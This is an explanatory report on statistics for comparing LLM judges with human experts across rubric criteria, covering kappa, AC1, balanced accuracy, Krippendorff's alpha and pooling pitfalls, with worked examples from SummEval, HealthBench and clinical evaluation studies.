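# Agreement and dissent across criteria: measuring whether AI judges disagree where human experts do

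## What is being compared when several judges score the same answers on several criteria?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, writes texts that can't be scored against an answer key, because two good summaries of the same article may hardly share a sentence. Researchers used to pay people to read and score such texts, and many still do, but people are slow and expensive. Researchers now often give the text to a second language model, called an LLM judge, tell it what to look for and ask for a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this method for chatbots and reported that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Later evidence is more mixed. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models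 on 20 collections of human-scored texts and found that agreement with people varied widely depending on the quality being judged and the expertise of the human raters.

Judges often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria of the kind teachers use for marking essays. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall grade, from analytic ones, which ask for a separate score on each quality, and atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no statements such as "advises seeing a doctor". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe software that puts each criterion to each judge in a separate call, so that a good impression on one criterion is less likely to colour the score on the next. The software then adds up the verdicts. Let v be 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0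 if it does not, and let w be the weight of that criterion. Then

score = (sum of v × w over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights),

with anything below 0 counted as 0. Weights can be negative, for things an answer should not do. If two requirements carry 5 and 3 points and a dangerous error carries −4, an answer that meets the 5-point requirement, misses the other and makes the error scores (5 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.125.

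Numbers like this one serve as benchmark results. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, a GPT-4.1 judge grades replies to 5,000 conversations against 48,562 physician-written criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). On a successor, HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 in a product for clinicians scored 59.0 and doctors' own answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Such numbers also serve as training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the answers that score higher. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores. *Rubricon* (2026) used rubric scores for both purposes in one experiment, first as the reward for training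 a model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and then to test it on 500 prompts it had not seen. A judge that misreads a single criterion can therefore distort a published result and also train the same error into another model.

One precaution is to use several judges. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. Panels are now common. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores for the output of ten models on 300 patient records, far more than its expert panels could supply. Three judge models scored everything, and the final score was the mean of the three.

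### A table with three dimensions

Suppose three experts and three judges score three answers to health questions on two criteria, with 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

| Criterion | Answer | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
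| Advises seeing a doctor | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 36 scores vary along three dimensions: the item (here an answer), the criterion and the rater. Each row of the table is a cell, meaning one item judged on one criterion, and a cell is the smallest unit on which the two panels can be compared. Almost every published figure comes from collapsing this table along at least one dimension, and each way of doing so loses different information.

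Merging the raters gives a pooled label, usually the mean, median or majority of the human scores. The experts gave answer B the scores 1, 0 and 0 on plain language, and gave answer C three zeros on advising a doctor. The median and majority are 0 in both cases, although the experts were unanimous only about answer C. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) use the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating such a label as the uniquely correct one. In one dataset they re-analysed, six volunteers had rated 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. All six gave the same score for how well the message described what had changed in only 8.5% of cases, and for how well it explained why in 21%.

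Merging the criteria gives an overall score. Expert 3 and Judge 3 each say answer A meets one of the two criteria, so their overall scores match even though they disagree on both criteria.

Averaging over the items gives one figure for each criterion, which is the usual measure of how well a system performs. Experts and judges both give five "met" verdicts out of nine on advising a doctor. The average doesn't show that an expert withheld a "met" verdict from answer B, while a judge withheld one from answer A.

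The rater dimension can also be missing from the data before anyone analyzes them. In a collection of code summaries that He and colleagues used, three out of nine people rated each summary, but the released file lists the three scores without rater identities. A column in that file therefore doesn't correspond to one person, and nobody can tell from the file whether one of the nine was unusually strict.

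### Disagreement, dissent and whether the dissent overlaps

Three questions about the table sound alike: whether the judge gives the label the humans gave, how often each panel splits, and whether the two panels split over the same items. Disagreement is a difference between a judge and the humans it is compared with, while dissent is a split within one panel, human or artificial. Either can occur without the other.

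On the criterion of advising a doctor, the judges' majority label matches the experts' for all three answers. Each panel splits on one answer in three, so their dissent rates also match, but the experts split over B and the judges over A. On the criterion of plain language, the majority labels differ for answer B, and the experts split on two answers while the judges split on only one. However, the answer that divides the judges also divides the experts.

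Three answers are too few to show much, so this example uses 100 answers and one criterion. The majority of three judges matches the majority of three experts on every answer, and each panel splits on 20 of them, as follows.

| | Judges split | Judges unanimous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts split | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Experts unanimous | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The judges' majority verdict matches the experts' on all 100 answers, and if the three judges dissent about equally often, each matches the expert majority on 93 or 94. Both panels split on 20% of the answers, but the experts are no more likely to split where the judges do. They split on 20% of the answers that divide the judges (4 of 20) and 20% of those that do not (16 of 80). Two unrelated panels would be expected to have the same overlap of four answers (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). A clinic that sent its physicians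 only the answers that divided the judges would catch four of the 20 contested answers and accept the other 16 without review.

The evidence is mixed on whether real panels behave like this. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found that judges and humans have trouble with largely different cells, while *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models differ most over texts that divide people. The usual statistics would not settle the question. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that is more careful than most, had three judges and three humans score the same 300 items and reported agreement within each panel separately from the correlation between the panels' averages. Scores fell within one point of each other 92% of the time among the judges and 79% among the humans. These percentages measure dissent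 within each panel, and the correlation measures disagreement between the panels, but finding out whether judges and humans dissent on the same items requires a separate item-by-item count.

Counting matches and splits is also a little crude. Two raters who say "met" to nearly everything will match often by luck alone, which is why researchers prefer statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha that correct for it. The dissent rate has a different weakness: it grows with the panel. Suppose every rater independently says "met" with a probability of 90%. Two raters will then split 18% of the time and nine raters 61% of the time, with no difference at all in how contentious the items are. Comparing nine judges with two physicians on the share of split cells would make the judges look quarrelsome for no reason. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement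 in HealthBench*, use, among other measures, the share of rater pairs that differ:

D = 2 × (number who say met) × (number who say not met) ÷ (n × (n − 1)),

where n is the number of raters. A one-to-one tie gives 1, a two-to-one split 0.67 and a three-to-two split 0.6, whereas a plain yes-or-no count of splits treats all of them alike. In the example with 90% the expected value of D is 0.18 for a panel of any size, so it allows a fair comparison between panels of different sizes.

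An agreement profile lists judge–human agreement criterion by criterion. A dissent profile records how often a panel splits on each criterion, and on which items. These labels are descriptive, and the studies use other names for these quantities. He and colleagues sort items into "consensus strata" according to how closely the human raters agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures "panel entropy" and "human entropy", the spread of votes among judges and among people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* uses "Gini impurity", the chance that two votes drawn at random, with replacement, differ. Cong and colleagues compute a "residual hardness" for each cell, which is the average distance between its scores and the predictions of a statistical model that accounts for the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the criterion's difficulty. "Disagreement"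 is the word most likely to mislead, because Borgohain and Mariathas, like many others, use it for splits among the physicians, which this report calls dissent.

### Two datasets that keep coming back

Few collections keep the whole table, with individual scores from several qualified people on several criteria. Two that do have become standard material.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected scores for 1,600 summaries, which 16 automatic systems had written of the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences) and relevance (whether the summary picks out what matters). Each summary has one cell per criterion, which makes 6,400 cells, and each cell holds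 eight scores, for a total of 51,200.

After a first round of scoring, the experts reviewed the cells where their scores differed by more than two points, this time seeing their colleagues' scores. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Relevance and coherence remained the most disputed criteria. The final scores therefore probably show less disagreement than three experts working alone would have produced.

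A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends heavily on which humans are used. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowdworkers'. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with both groups and found an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. A claim that a judge "correlates with human ratings on SummEval" therefore means little unless it names the panel. Narayanan also warns that one widely available copy of the data contains only averaged scores, so it can't be used to study dissent.

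The other dataset comes from HealthBench. To check the benchmark's judge, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on whether particular replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report that this meta-evaluation set holds 60,896 verdicts, each "met" or "not met", from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cells, each of which is one reply to one conversation, judged on one criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 3,671 conversations. The set has only 34 criteria, which are shared across conversations, and some have identical wording. They are separate from the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations in the main benchmark.

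Physicians found the criterion met in 77% of their verdicts and split on 22.5% of the cells. Borgohain and Mariathas also report the split rate for each of seven groups of criteria, which gives a coarse dissent profile. Physicians split most often on whether a reply asks for missing context (30.0%), less often on referrals to emergency care (25.8%) and least often on how a reply handles uncertainty (19.2%).

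In SummEval, every expert scored every summary on every criterion, but each cell of HealthBench's table has labels from only two to five of the 186 physicians, and 94.1% of cells have exactly two. On most of the cells where physicians dissent, they are therefore tied. There is no majority label for a judge to match, and any answer it gives sides with one physician against the other. Kohli worked with short reasoning problems that had 100 human labels each, enough to easily tell a 55–45 split from a 95–5 split. In a HealthBench cell with two physicians, either split could show up as the same one-to-one tie.

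## Which statistic measures agreement on a single criterion?

For one judge, one expert and one yes-or-no criterion, all the usual statistics start from four counts.

| | Judge says "met" | Judge says "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert says "met" | a | b |
| Expert says "not met" | c | d |

With n answers in total,

raw agreement = (a + d) ÷ n.

Percent agreement measures how often a user who relies on the judge gets the label the expert would have given. But if the expert labels 95% of answers "met", a judge that labels every answer "met" without reading any will agree with the expert 95% of the time.

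Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach. Suppose the expert says "met" at a rate of p = (a + b) ÷ n and the judge at a rate of q = (a + c) ÷ n. If neither label depended on the other, the two would match on a share of answers equal to

chance agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q),

and

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

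Kappa is 1 when the labels always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often. The judge that labels everything "met" has a kappa of 0.

Reporting correlation coefficients alongside kappa adds less information than it seems to. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that on yes-or-no labels the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number. Reporting more than one of them therefore adds no information. Kappa differs from that number, and the gap grows as the judge's "met" rate moves away from the expert's. In their example, with counts of 40, 10, 20 and 30, the expert says "met" half the time and the judge 60% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.400 and a phi of 0.408.

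### The base-rate problem

The table shows three criteria, each with 100 answers and 90% raw agreement. They differ only in how often the two raters say "met". The middle row comes from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026). The text below explains the columns after kappa.

| Both say "met" | a, b, c, d | Chance agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Balanced accuracy | Agreement on "met" | Agreement on "not met" |
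|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 45, 5, 5, 45 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% of the time | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 82% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 95% of the time | 90, 5, 5, 0 | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the expert found five answers that miss the criterion, and the judge found five different ones. The judge's labels still match the expert's on 90% of answers, but they don't help a user who wants to know *which* answers fail, as the kappa of −0.05 indicates. Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox", although the two statistics measure different things.

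If both raters give every answer the same label, chance agreement is 100% and kappa becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. An undefined result seems right to me, because neither rater had a chance to tell a good answer from a bad one.

When one rater gives every item the same rating and the other does not, kappa is exactly 0, however high the raw agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch advise listing such criteria with their counts and marking them "not applicable", because dropping them or entering a zero would mislead.

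Kappas are also hard to compare across criteria with different base rates. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the answers that meet a criterion and 90% of those that don't. Its kappa is 0.80 if half of the answers meet the criterion, 0.72 if 80% do, and 0.43 if 95% do, although the judge is equally good in all three cases. This undermines the popular Landis and Koch scale, which would label the agreement "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) in the first two cases and "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) in the third. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

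### The case for and against AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. If m is the average of the two raters' "met" rates,

chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × m × (1 − m).

AC1 assumes that raters agree by luck only when they guess. Two guesses on a yes-or-no question match half the time, and Gwet estimates the share of guesses as 4 × m × (1 − m), which is 1 when the labels are evenly divided and 0 when they are all the same. The chance term is half that share, or 2 × m × (1 − m). It can't exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, and it shrinks towards zero as the labels become lopsided. In the last row of the table it is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905 = 0.89.

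The argument for AC1 is that kappa attributes too many matches to chance. If 95 of 100 replies plainly advise seeing a doctor, two careful readers will agree on those 95 because they read them correctly, not because they guessed. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, made the case for AC1 with personality-disorder diagnoses of 67 patients, though Gwet was a co-author. Some researchers who study LLM judges have adopted AC1. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and relies on raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK. On yes-or-no labels, PABAK equals 2 × raw agreement − 1, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement.

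However, AC1 can be high even when the raters' labels are unrelated. Suppose two raters ignore the answers and each roll a 20-sided die, saying "not met" only on a 1. They will agree about 90.5% of the time. Their expected kappa is 0, but their AC1 is about 0.90, slightly higher than that of the pair in the table. A judge that always says "met" has an AC1 of 0.95 against an expert who says "met" 95% of the time. AC1's formula assumes that raters who mostly give the same label are not guessing, but they may be. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that readers cannot compare AC1 with kappa or apply the Landis and Koch labels to it.

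*Reliability without Validity* (2026) argues the opposite, that kappa or Krippendorff's alpha should be the headline figure. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark with three possible verdicts, it reports raw agreement of 80–85% but a kappa near 0.48. It attributes the gap to a chance agreement rate of about one third, but that rate would give a kappa between 0.70 and 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 requires a chance rate of roughly 62–71%, which suggests the labels were much less evenly distributed. Despite this error, the paper is right that high raw agreement can coincide with a much lower chance-corrected score, which was already known. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Llama-3 8B agreed with human annotators well over 80% of the time but scored only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa.

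AC1 is the wrong main statistic to report for a judge meant to catch rare failures. It can show that a low kappa occurred with few mismatches, but raw agreement shows that more simply.

### Balanced accuracy

If the expert's labels count as the truth, there is another way round the base rate, which is to score the judge separately on the two kinds of answer:

sensitivity = a ÷ (a + b), specificity = d ÷ (c + d),

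balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2.

A judge that always says "met" gets 0.50, whatever the base rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing between judges when the aim is to compare AI models. Their argument rests on a short derivation. If a share x of a model's answers truly meets the criterion, the judge will report

sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x).

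The difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. A judge with a higher J shrinks true differences less. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J.

In one case, two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 answers, 83 of which were violations. Judge A caught 63 and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B scores higher on raw agreement (90% against 85%) and kappa (0.42 against 0.38), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). If one model broke the policy ten percentage points more often than another, A would show a gap of about 6.1 points and B about 4.9. A team that had to act on every alarm might still prefer B because it raises fewer false ones.

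Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of them, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy. The simulation did not include kappa, which they dismiss because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That objection is fair, but on many health criteria the experts disagree with each other. Balanced accuracy also depends on very few answers when one label is rare. In the last row of the table, the specificity of zero comes from five answers.

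### Ordered scores and more than two raters

On a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa uses squared distances:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores for the same answer) ÷ (average squared difference if the judge's scores were shuffled among the answers).

Rank correlation drops the distances altogether. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and takes the ordinary correlation of the ranks:

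Spearman correlation = covariance of the ranks ÷ product of their standard deviations.

Suppose an expert gives 25 answers each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores every answer one point higher. Raw agreement is 0% and plain kappa is −0.23, but weighted kappa is 0.71 and the rank correlation is 1. Rank correlation suits a user who only wants to sort answers from worst to best. It is the wrong choice if a score of 4 means "safe to publish", because it does not detect a constant offset.

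Weighting without a chance correction brings back the base-rate problem. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), two instructors graded students' research proposals and peer reviews. On the "additional points" criteria for reviews, quadratic-weighted raw agreement was 0.98 while Krippendorff's alpha was −0.01. Zyska and colleagues prefer raw agreement because more than 90% of the scores were identical on several criteria. But two people who picked scores at random on a three-point scale would reach 0.67 on this measure, which makes the average of 0.62 on the methodology criteria look poor.

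Krippendorff's alpha fits panels, including panels with gaps. It is

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement,

where "disagreement" covers any difference between two raters' scores, including those within one panel. The observed part comes from pairs of scores for the same answer, and the expected part from pairs drawn at random from all the scores. For ordered scales, squared differences can take the place of simple mismatches. Say three physicians give answer A the labels 1, 1 and 1, two give answer B 1 and 0, two give answer C 0 and 0, and only one labels answer D. D drops out because it has no pair. Seven labels remain, four of them 1 and three 0. Two of the seven belong to a mismatched pair, so observed disagreement is 2/7. Two labels drawn at random from the seven differ with a probability of 4/7. Alpha is therefore 1 − (2/7) ÷ (4/7) = 0.5.

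With complete yes-or-no labels, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, another statistic for several raters. Rao and Callison-Burch put the difference at about 0.001 for three judges and 100 items, so there is no reason to report both. On ordered scales, it is useful to report alpha with a rank correlation. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges reached an alpha of only 0.42 on one criterion, sensitivity to noise. The rank correlations were nearly the same as the alphas, so the judges differed in how they ordered the answers, not just in how generously they scored them.

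### Six safety criteria

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gave six judge models the same six yes-or-no questions about replies written by GPT-4o mini. One set of 300 replies answered requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions. A second set of 56 answered openly harmful requests, for example about violence. No human labelled the replies, so the results measure how far the judges agreed with one another, not whether they were right. The figures are for English.

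| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Harmful requests: raw agreement | Harmful requests: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

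Raw agreement on helpfulness is 90% for both sets, yet alpha is 0.19 for the advice replies and 0.78 for the replies to harmful requests. Together, these figures imply that the rarer label accounts for only 6–7% of verdicts on the advice replies, compared with about a third on the replies to harmful requests. Among the advice replies, explanation has the second-lowest raw agreement of the criteria but the highest alpha.

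The refusal figure for advice shows that an alpha can depend on very few replies. If the judges split three to three over a single reply and all said "no refusal" about the other 299, raw agreement would be 99.8% and alpha would be 0.40, as in the table. Neither number is much evidence of whether these judges can recognise a refusal.

A low alpha can also result from judges applying different standards, rather than from the base rate. On the safety of advice, the judges agreed 74% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement, and the labels were not extremely lopsided. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges were far more lenient.

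### A chemistry exam

A comparison with human graders comes from RiceChem, a collection of 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions, marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric to grade a held-out part of it with Gemini 3 Flash, which saw five marked examples first. On the question about the law of multiple proportions the judge matched the human grader in 86.2% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.489. On a question about light and electrons it matched in only 73.7%, yet kappa was 0.492. Students had found the first question easy and met most of its criteria more than 80% of the time, so there was more agreement to be had by chance. (Each figure pools six criteria, which can hide further differences.)

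A separate run gives results for single criteria, with about 30 answers each. On each of two criteria for the easy question, the judge matched the grader on 27 of 29 answers (93.1%), but kappa was 0.473 for the first and 0.000 for the second. These values imply that the judge and the grader agreed on one "not met" answer for the first criterion and on none for the second. One student's answer therefore accounts for the difference between "moderate" agreement and none.

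The worst result was on a criterion that gave partial credit for explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy. The judge matched the grader on only 5 of 32 answers, and kappa was −0.385. Lopsided labels don't explain this result. The judge tended to give credit where the grader had not. A likely reason is that the rubric had a separate criterion for a full explanation, worth twice as much. A grader who has awarded full credit has no reason to award partial credit too, but a judge that sees one criterion at a time may reasonably count a full explanation as including a partial one. Raw agreement and kappa are both low here, but neither identifies the cause.

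### What to report for each criterion

The safest course is to publish the four counts for every criterion, since readers can then calculate any statistic they prefer. Next to them belong two figures that keep the labels apart:

agreement on "met" = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c),

agreement on "not met" = 2d ÷ (2d + b + c).

These are 0.95 and 0.00 in the last row of the first table, which explains why raw agreement looks very high and kappa very low. Kappa can accompany them as a summary, preferably for comparing judges on the same answers and the same criterion.

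Even these two figures can't replace the counts. Suppose one judge fails ten answers that the expert passed, giving counts of 40, 10, 0 and 50, and another passes ten that the expert failed, giving counts of 40, 0, 10 and 50. Both have 90% raw agreement, a kappa of 0.80 and the same agreement on each label. Only the counts show that the first judge is too strict and the second too lenient, which is often the most useful thing to know about a judge.

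Some judges may also answer "cannot assess", and the report should state how it handled those verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 answers, in 30 of which the judge, the human or both abstained. Leaving out those 30 gives raw agreement of 71.4% and a kappa of 0.416. Counting each abstention as "not met" gives 70.0% and 0.394, and treating it as a third label gives 60.0% and 0.370.

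## How can a good overall score hide disagreement on particular criteria?

An AI judge can agree fairly well with experts overall and still disagree with them often on one criterion. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of AI answers to 25 requests in their own field, and gave GPT-4 the same pairs. For each pair, the raters chose the better answer overall and then on two narrower criteria, such as accuracy or clarity. GPT-4's overall choice matched the psychologists' 60% of the time. When the researchers told it to act as an expert psychologist, overall agreement rose to 64%, but agreement on clarity fell from 70% to 40%.

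These percentages rest on very few comparisons. The narrower questions covered five aspects, so each aspect had only about ten comparisons per field. The fall on clarity amounts to about three comparisons, and the overall rise to one request in 25. The written explanations are better evidence of a real difference. GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts wanted a short answer that a client could follow.

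### Pooling labels from different criteria

Researchers often put the labels for all criteria into one table of counts and calculate a single kappa. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports kappas of 0.69 and 0.64 between its judge and two human reviewers, based on 200 labels. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.76, based on 664 labels. Kappa is supposed to remove the agreement that label frequencies alone would produce, but a pooled kappa uses the label frequencies across all criteria, which may differ greatly from those of any one criterion.

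Suppose an expert and a judge each label 100 answers on two criteria, whether the answer addresses the question and whether it mentions drug interactions. Both mark the first criterion as met in 90% of answers and the second in 10%, but within each criterion their labels are unrelated.

| Criterion | Both "met" | Only expert "met" | Only judge "met" | Neither | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
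|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Mentions drug interactions | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Both criteria pooled | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |

In the pooled row, each rater marks "met" 100 times out of 200, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. The judge reached this kappa without reading any answers, just by knowing which criterion answers usually meet.

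The size of the effect depends on how far apart the criteria are. If the judge and the expert have the same "met" rate on each criterion but their labels are otherwise unrelated, and every criterion has the same number of answers, then

pooled kappa = (variance of the "met" rates across criteria) ÷ (m × (1 − m)),

where m is the average "met" rate. In the example this is 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64. With rates of 60% and 40% it would be only 0.04, so pooling does little harm when the criteria are about equally easy to meet. Pooling can also lower kappa, if the judge says "met" most often on the criteria where the expert says it least.

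Changing the statistic doesn't necessarily reveal this disagreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) compares judges with physicians on HealthBench using macro F1. As the paper explains, this averages agreement across the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", not across the 34 criteria. In the pooled row above, macro F1 is 0.82.

Anyone who needs a single number can work out chance separately for each criterion and then add up:

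within-criterion kappa = 1 − (all observed mismatches) ÷ (mismatches expected by chance on each criterion, summed).

The example has 36 observed mismatches in total and 18 expected on each of the two criteria, so the result is 1 − 36 ÷ 36 = 0. This calculation needs a reasonable number of answers per criterion, which many benchmarks lack because each criterion applies to only one question. In *BLUEX v2*, reviewers marked answers from five models, so no criterion can have more than five answers. In such cases, it is probably best to group similar criteria, such as all those that require a calculation, and treat each group as one criterion.

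Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, published both the pooled kappas and the separate ones. They collected replies from four chatbots to 16 messages, adapted from published case descriptions, in which a user describes delusions or hallucinations. Two people and three judge models answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies. Clinicians helped write the questions, but the two human raters had no clinical training. The raters settled their differences by discussion, and their agreed labels became the standard for the judge models.

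Over all 448 cells, kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. The majority vote of the three reached 0.74, close to the 0.80 between the two people before their discussion. On single criteria, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The majority vote scored 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, where Gemini scored 1.00, but only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished the delusion.

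If the labels were evenly divided, 64 replies would give a margin of error of about 0.23 on either side of 0.34. The margin is wider if the labels are lopsided, but the gap to 0.97 is unlikely to be due to chance. The panel was also weakest at an important task, spotting replies that embellish a delusion. In the most alarming reply that Reese and colleagues describe, Llama told a user who claimed to have magical powers, and enemies that looked like green shadows, to consider a physical or metaphysical protective barrier. A team that saw only the 0.74 might use the panel to screen for replies like this one.

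### Opposite errors that cancel

Adding up criterion scores can also hide disagreement, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a judge scores every answer one point higher than the experts on clarity and one point lower on safety. Its totals match theirs exactly, so any agreement statistic calculated on the totals will be perfect, although raw agreement on each criterion is 0%.

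Something close to this happened in a study of medical advice in Rwanda, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026). The study used 524 questions from community health workers, with answers written by five language models and by local clinicians. Six Rwandan clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, with two clinicians scoring each answer independently and then discussing any scores more than one point apart. Five judge models scored the same answers with the same rubric.

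The researchers first used odds ratios to compare each judge's scores with the clinicians' across all criteria combined. A ratio of 1 means that the judge and the clinicians are equally likely to give a higher score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far too lenient (5.81), and GPT-5 was far too harsh (0.33). Only Claude Opus 4.1 was close to the clinicians (0.88), but its margin of error was too wide to pass the study's equivalence test.

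The researchers then compared average scores on each criterion. They called a judge equivalent to the clinicians if they could be at least 95% sure that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' score. Claude passed on only four of the 11 criteria. On the others it was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too harsh, so the errors partly cancelled in the overall ratio. MedGemma passed on three criteria, GPT-5 on two, Gemini on one and GPT-OSS on none.

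Even the four passes may overstate Claude's agreement with clinicians, because differences in scores can cancel out across answers as well as across criteria. A judge that scores half the answers a point too high and the other half a point too low has the right average but scores every answer wrong. Williams and colleagues also measured agreement answer by answer, and found an average weighted kappa of 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.53 between two judges.

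Panels were meant to balance lenient judges against harsh ones. A plain average of all five judges' scores was equivalent to the clinicians' scores on only one criterion. The best panel, which gave most of the weight to Claude and Gemini, was equivalent on five. However, the researchers chose those weights to best fit the same clinician scores they then tested the panel against, so it would probably do worse on new answers.

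No judge or panel passed on demographic bias. The clinicians saw potential for bias in some of the answers, though they did not always agree about which, while virtually all the judges gave every answer a perfect score. Averaging the judges' scores can't correct an error they all share, and the error barely changes the overall score because demographic bias is only one of 11 criteria. The judges date from 2025 and worked from one fairly simple prompt, so a newer model or a prompt with more local detail might do better.

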